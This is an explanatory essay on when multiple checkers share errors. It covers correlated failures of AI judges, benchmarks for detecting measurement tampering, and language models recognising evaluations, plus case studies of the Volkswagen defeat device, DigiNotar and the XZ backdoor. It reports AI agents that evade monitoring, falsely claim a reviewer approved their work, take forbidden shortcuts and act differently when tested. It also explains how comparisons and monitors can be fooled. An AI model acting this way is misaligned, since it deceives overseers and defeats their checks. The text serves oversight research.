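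Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

### Cases where every model fails

The average correlation between pairs does not determine how often all members of a panel fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if independent. These rates can occur when the number of wrong models is always zero or two, so the three never all fail together, but they can also occur when the number is always one or three, and all three fail together a quarter of the time.

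Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failures directly. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could get those problems right. A calculation that used the correlation of every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

A vote can also fail when some of the models are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

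An alarm raised whenever any two models differed would have missed far fewer errors than the vote did. All 15 models were right on 95 of the 305 questions and all were wrong on 5. If a lawyer had checked every question that raised the alarm, at most 5 errors would have gone undetected, but the lawyer would have had to check at least 205 questions.

### Reading answers and reading activations

Two models might give the same wrong answer even though the information inside them differs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether examining the models' internals would make shared errors rarer. They used 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models judged the same claims from five datasets covering subjects such as simple facts, popular misconceptions and film reviews.

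The researchers obtained each model's verdict in two ways. One was its text answer, based on the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. The other was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. They trained the probes on claims whose truth they knew. They measured false agreement as the share of false claims that both views accepted.

Text answers were heavily biased towards "Yes", which produced a false-agreement rate of 30.2%. A fairer comparison adjusted the cut-off so that each model's text answers accepted as many claims as its probe. This lowered the rate to 13.3%, compared with 9.1% for the probes. The correlation formula from the theory section splits each figure into two parts.

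| | Text answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |

Almost all the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 versus 0.25). The probes also had an advantage because, unlike the text answers, they were trained on labelled examples. False agreement halved on popular misconceptions but hardly changed on simple facts.

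Choosing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure a particular pair than to rely on the models being from different families.

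### Proving shared errors without an answer key

All of these measurements required known answers. Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without known answers, that two models share some errors. It extends the negation probes described earlier from one model to two. Each model judges two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim.

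Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them:

- In 6 pairs, both models also accept the true claim. These contradictions prove 6 shared errors, even to someone who doesn't know which claims are true.
- In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. That model's answers are consistent, so they look just like correct answers.

The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the provable minimum, or consistency floor, is 6%. No amount of unlabelled data can reveal the other 4 percentage points without further assumptions. If the two claims in one of those pairs swapped truth values, the shared error would become a shared correct answer, but the models' verdicts would not change.

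After the adjustment for the "Yes" bias, the floor accounted for between 30% and 78% of the text answers' false agreement, depending on the dataset. For the probes, it accounted for between 5% and 77%. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent and so hid more of their errors. Two models that never contradict themselves have a floor of zero, however often they are wrong. The method also fails if both claims in a pair are true or both are false.

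The floor shows that shared errors exist, but it doesn't show where the consistent ones are. One way to look for them is to review the accepted claims on which either probe was least certain. In the least certain tenth, 23% of claims were false agreements, compared with 10% in a random sample. A classifier trained to detect false agreements worked well on the dataset it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.82 for one type of probe, but its AUROC was only about 0.65 on new datasets. It did no better with both models' activations than with only the more useful model's.

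### Sensors that an AI could fake together

The shared errors described so far were accidental, but an AI system that can interfere with the instruments used to check its work could cause such errors on purpose. For example, a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests could change the tests instead of fixing the program. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where several measurements all falsely indicate success. Comparing the measurements with one another doesn't reveal the error in these cases, because they all agree.

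One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each take several actions. Three measurements then check the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock of the same hardness remains. The protector has also rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is safe.

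Each dataset has a trusted and an untrusted part. The trusted examples are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. The untrusted examples are more complicated. They include real positives, where the measurements are right, and fake positives, where every measurement is positive but the outcome did not happen. The detector must score real positives higher than fake ones, without training labels that distinguish them.

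The researchers looked for a second view inside a language model trained to predict the measurements. To predict correctly that an empty vault will pass all three checks, the model may have to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations. They tried several ways of finding it:

- Train a detector only on trusted examples and hope that it learns to recognise the outcome rather than the measurements.
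- Train a probe to recognise untrusted examples where the measurements contradict one another, as they do when tampering only partly succeeds. Complete fakes may show similar signs.
- Train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, and suspect the examples that look least like the trusted ones.
- Remove the part of the activations that indicates whether all the measurements are positive, then train a probe on trusted examples. The probe has to rely on something else, which may be the truth.

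Another method left some of the untrusted data out of part of the training.

On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to matching a detector trained on the true answers. A second dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that must make a certain profit and may forge a bank's website to fool an auditor. The probe trained on contradictory measurements worked best there but was far from perfect, and some simpler detectors ranked fakes above real successes. The same probe also beat the baselines on an artificial text-editing task.

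No method made much progress on the most realistic dataset, where the task was to distinguish correct functions from those that merely passed their tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

No AI system in the benchmark chose to tamper with anything. The researchers themselves wrote the tampering actions for the vault programs, and they prompted GPT-4 to produce the stories. Their most successful probe also needs examples of tampering that partly failed, which an AI that always tampered successfully would not provide.

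Later work has kept looking for cases that a model processes differently from trusted ones. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all their models and tasks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor in language models. However, a backdoor has a specific trigger, and a method that detects backdoors may not detect an AI that fakes its sensor readings in new ways.

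### What imperfect checkers still catch

A checker that shares many errors with the model it checks can still be useful. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, when the more accurate probe made an error, the second probe disagreed with it about 40% of the time. That is poor protection if one missed error would be a disaster, but it is better than having no checker. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that outperformed every individual judge, even though it provided only about 2.6 effective votes.

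Making checkers more accurate usually helps more than making them more diverse. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 8.8% of false claims will get past both models. Halving the correlation reduces this to 6.4%, while halving both error rates reduces it to 3.7%. Even if the more accurate models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be only 5.5%.

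*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels of newer models on two benchmarks in which a judge has to pick the better of two answers.

| Panel | Effective votes, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Effective votes, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority right, PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
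| The five open-weight models and six frontier models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, the panel of the three leading models had the fewest effective votes but the best results, because each model was right at least 91% of the time. On the safety benchmark PKU-SafeRLHF, those three models were only slightly more accurate than the others, and the mixed panel did best. Chen also found that a diverse group of models beats a group of similar ones when the models are equally good. The effective number of votes is therefore a poor guide to which panel will be most accurate.

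A weak judge that makes different errors can be more useful for flagging possible errors than for voting. On RewardBench, the six frontier models were wrong 11% of the time on average and the open-weight ones 34%. The correlation between errors was about 0.44 for two frontier models, but only 0.07 for a frontier model and an open-weight one. These averages imply that a second frontier model would expose about half of a frontier model's errors and disagree with it in 11% of cases. An open-weight model would expose about 57% but disagree in 35% of cases, so catching a few more errors would require investigating about three times as many disagreements.

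Panels of judges are less dependable when another model learns from their scores. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging several judges' scores cancels the errors that differ between them but leaves the shared ones, which the model can then exploit. In practice, panels often reduce this exploitation, especially if the judges already differed before being trained as judges.

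## Case reports: how deceivers beat a comparison

Most of the deceivers in the experiments were volunteers, programs that researchers had installed, or models they had prompted. Outside the laboratory, companies and intruders with much more at stake have beaten comparisons that other people relied on. Some recognised a test and behaved well until it was over. Others gave each observer a different but consistent story, or hid their work where nobody was making comparisons.

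### How Volkswagen's cars passed the laboratory test

A manufacturer that wants to sell diesel cars in the United States must show that they emit little nitrogen oxide (NOx), which harms the lungs and contributes to smog. The official test takes place indoors, where the car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software that detected emissions tests, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx. The agency's formal notice to the company lists the signs the software used to recognize a test, including the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers.

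Repeating the test in a second laboratory would have produced false agreement instead of exposing the software, because both laboratories would have followed the same schedule and measured the same clean exhaust.

The successful comparison was between emissions in the laboratory and emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California, each carrying a portable exhaust analyser. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) identifies the cars only by letter. The university later confirmed in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens.

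| | Car A (Volkswagen) | Car B (Volkswagen) | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx in the laboratory, with a limit of 0.043 g/km | 0.022 g/km | 0.016 g/km | Not tested |
| NOx on the road, compared with the limit | 15 to 35 times | 5 to 20 times | At or below, except about 10 times on hills |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory.

Thompson and colleagues could rule out several innocent explanations. The cars' computers reported no faults. The engines were already warm on the road, so they should have run cleaner than in the laboratory test, which includes a cold start. The portable analyser was also accurate enough. When car B ran on the rollers with both the laboratory instruments and the portable analyser attached, the laboratory instruments measured 0.018 g/km and the analyser measured 0.015 g/km.

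Still, the gap did not prove that anyone had cheated. Hills raised car C's emissions too. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, car B averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady speed. The report's conclusions covered only the three cars.

### From a discrepancy to an admission

Regulators took another 16 months to establish the cause. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars in December 2014 for a supposed repair. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) tested the repaired cars and found only a limited improvement. Regulators then made clear they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. Volkswagen finally admitted that the cars had a second engine calibration meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA,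 California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

Road testing worked because the software turned the controls fully on only when it detected some sign of a test. A drive to Seattle was ordinary driving, so it gave no such sign. To pass on the road as well, the cars would have had to keep the controls on all the time, which would have left nothing to hide. Similarly, a rootkit can pass a comparison of file listings if it stops hiding its files, but then the files are no longer concealed.

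Within days, the EPA told manufacturers it was adding tests to look for such software, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). An official said the agency would not tell them what the tests were. Like the verifier in the colouring game, the agency relied on questions the other side could not predict. European officials had begun work on road tests before the scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, and most of the European data came from members of the group that was adding road tests to the approval process. But software could also be designed to recognise a road test with fixed rules, so regulators also need some tests that manufacturers cannot prepare for.

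### Language models that recognise tests

Developers test a language model before they release it and assume that it will behave similarly with real users. That assumption is weaker if the model can recognise a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests.

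These results show what models can do when someone asks them, but a model may not consider the question unprompted. Developers look for unprompted awareness by reading what the model writes and by examining its activations with interpretability tools. The two methods often disagree. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the tests Anthropic published for its Mythos Preview model, says that the activations suggested awareness in 6.5% of the model's turns where its text did not mention a test. The text mentioned one in about 1.1% of turns. Anthropic also says that the later Mythos 5 has significant awareness that is "not always verbalized". An auditor who reads only the text will therefore miss much of this awareness.

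For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic reported that test awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use than in the audit.

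### Which way the awareness pushes

Volkswagen's software always made the cars look cleaner in tests. Some evidence suggests that language models also behave better when they recognize a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers damped internal features that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the model then mentioned being tested much less and misbehaved more.

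peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. After peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

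OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents on long tasks respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. It found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially improved its results, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

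This may explain why peralice's added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The line revealed that the task was a test and gave a strong hint about what the test measured. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

A model can also behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 may have done in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. A model may therefore behave better or worse in a test than it does in real use, and an auditor can't correct for the difference without knowing its direction.

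### Getting a view from real use

A record of what a language model does for real users is the equivalent of a road test. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Around 2% of the sessions included severe cases of evading monitoring, and around 2% included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

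Such records exist only after release. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI gets a similar view earlier. The company takes past conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue them from some point. The new model receives realistic requests, but part of each conversation still comes from a different model. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a conversation looked depended partly on which company's model had produced it, even after they replaced the last nine messages.

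A commenter on *Predicting LLM safety before release* says that models also mention being tested in real deployments, for example after a tool returns an error. If so, comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use includes some real situations that the model mistakes for tests.

OpenAI acknowledges that independent evaluators generally can't see records of real use, because users' conversations are private. Someone who wants to check an AI company's figures usually needs the company's help, whereas West Virginia's engineers could check Volkswagen's figures with only a car, a road and an analyser.

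### The DigiNotar fraud

A liar who can't recognize a test may still be able to tell observers apart. When a browser connects to a bank, it must check that the site at the other end belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular web address. The signature comes from a certificate authority, a company that browser makers trust to check such claims. In 2011, a browser would accept a certificate for almost any site from any of the many authorities.

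That summer an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. Someone who controlled part of the network in Iran used that certificate to pose as Google, which made it possible to read people's email. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the certificate, almost all of them in Iran.

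The victims saw a certificate with a valid signature, and everyone else saw Google's real one. Neither view contained anything suspicious. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in by 19 July and revoked some of the certificates, but it did not tell the public or the browser makers.

The fraud was discovered in late August because Google's browser, Chrome, contained a list of the keys that Google's sites should use. Chrome compared the certificate with this list, which the intruder could not change, and showed a warning. An Iranian user asked about the warning on a Google help forum. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks. But a browser can't carry such a list for every site.

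### Public logs of certificates

Google engineers proposed a more general solution, Certificate Transparency. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and browsers such as Chrome reject certificates without signed receipts from logs. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates they didn't order. In September 2015, the logs exposed certificates for google.com that Symantec, another authority, had issued without Google's permission. Symantec said they were for internal testing.

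A log must not be able to delete or change an entry unnoticed. It therefore publishes a signed fingerprint of its whole contents, which it calculates with a hash function, h. This turns any file into a short number, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same number. For a log with four certificates, the calculation combines them in pairs:

root = h( h(h(c₁), h(c₂)), h(h(c₃), h(c₄)) )

Changing any certificate changes the root. To prove that c₃ is in the log, the operator supplies h(c₄) and the combined hash of the first pair. The reader then calculates the root from these and c₃. For a log with a million certificates, such a proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order, with new entries only at the end.

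### Why the readers must compare notes

A dishonest log operator can still keep two versions of the log, which is called a split view. One version contains a fraudulent certificate for a bank, and the victim's browser sees only that version. The bank sees the other version and finds nothing wrong. Each version has its own signed root and is internally consistent, so every proof works, and a reader who sees only one version cannot detect the other by checking it.

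The two readers can expose the fraud at once by exchanging roots. Two different roots for logs of the same length can't both be right, and the operator has signed both. If the lengths differ, the readers can ask for proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the operator of a split log can't supply.

Here a single liar faces many observers and benefits if they stay apart, whereas in the colouring game the verifier has to keep the provers apart. The operator must keep the two versions separate permanently, because one exchange between the two groups of readers is enough to expose the deception.

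Exchanging notes is difficult because a browser that reports the certificates it has seen also reveals which sites its user visits, and an attacker who controls the user's connection can block the report. One solution is to use witnesses, independent organisations that check each new root against the last and add their own signatures. Suppose there are ten witnesses and a browser accepts a root only if seven have signed it. Two conflicting roots need 14 signatures between them, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

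Chrome's basic rule offers weaker protection. It requires receipts from logs run by at least two different operators, so a fraudster has to corrupt or deceive both.

The exactness that makes cheating easy to prove also means the system does not tolerate accidents. In 2021 a single bit changed by mistake in a log run by DigiCert, and the signed root no longer matched the contents. Nobody suspected fraud, but DigiCert could not withdraw a root it had already signed, so it had to retire the log.

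### The XZ backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of file-compression tools included in many versions of Linux. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project and gradually earned enough trust to publish its releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads part of XZ, so the backdoor could have let the holder of a secret key run commands on those machines without a password.

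The source code of XZ was available in a public repository, where developers worked and anyone could see each change, and in a release package, which many Linux distributions used to build the software. Both contained the harmful code, disguised as damaged compressed files for testing the software, which no reviewer could read as ordinary code. But the script that extracted it during the build was only in the package, so a reviewer who read the repository would have found nothing that used the test files.

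Comparing the package with the repository would have shown the extra script. However, release packages often contain generated build files that developers leave out of the repository, so differences were normal. The script also had the same name as a standard GNU script, so a reviewer would have had to compare it with GNU's original to recognise the discrepancy. A reproducible build would not have exposed the backdoor, because the package itself contained it.

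Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while trying to get stable measurements of the database's speed. Freund noticed that remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and that a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to XZ and published the findings on 29 March 2024, before the backdoor reached the stable releases of the main Linux distributions.

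The attacker, Jia Tan, made the source code look right to reviewers and kept logins working for users, but did not match the normal login time. Nobody had set up timing as a check for tampering. The obvious countermeasure is to build software directly from the repository, or to explain every difference between the repository and the package. Either measure closes the gap Jia Tan used, but someone still has to examine the test files.

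### What known cases leave out

A case report can prove that a way of beating a comparison exists. The Volkswagen case, for example, shows that even a large company may program a product to recognise a test. Designers can also use case reports to ask whether a comparison would have caught a past deceiver.

Case reports can't show how often deception succeeds, because people write them only about deceptions that eventually failed. If investigators have caught ten deceivers, there might have been 11 in total, or 1,000. ICCT (2020) lists "whether there are defeat devices that have not been identified" among its questions about emissions from American vehicles.

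Chance played a large part in these discoveries. The ICCT had expected the American diesel cars to be clean. The West Virginia team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, and West Virginia University's slides (2019) say that "serendipity played a major role". The DigiNotar intruder happened to impersonate a company that also made a browser, and Freund was measuring something else when he made his discovery.

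The selection also makes deceivers look careless. In all three cases, a view they had overlooked exposed them, but a deceiver who overlooked nothing would not be among the known cases. Crude cheating is also easier to notice. If Volkswagen's cars had exceeded the limit by a factor of 1.5 instead of 15, engineers might have attributed the excess to hills on the route.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one audit of software packages finds n₁ backdoors, another finds n₂, and k are in both lists. If the audits are independent and every backdoor is equally easy to find, the second should find the same share of the first audit's backdoors as of all the others. The total is then about

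N ≈ n₁n₂ / k

If one audit finds 20 backdoors and the other finds 15, with 5 found by both, the estimated total is 60. The audits have found 30 different backdoors, so about 30 remain. But if both audits tend to find the same easy cases, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low. If there were 100 more backdoors that neither audit could detect, the estimate would still be 60.
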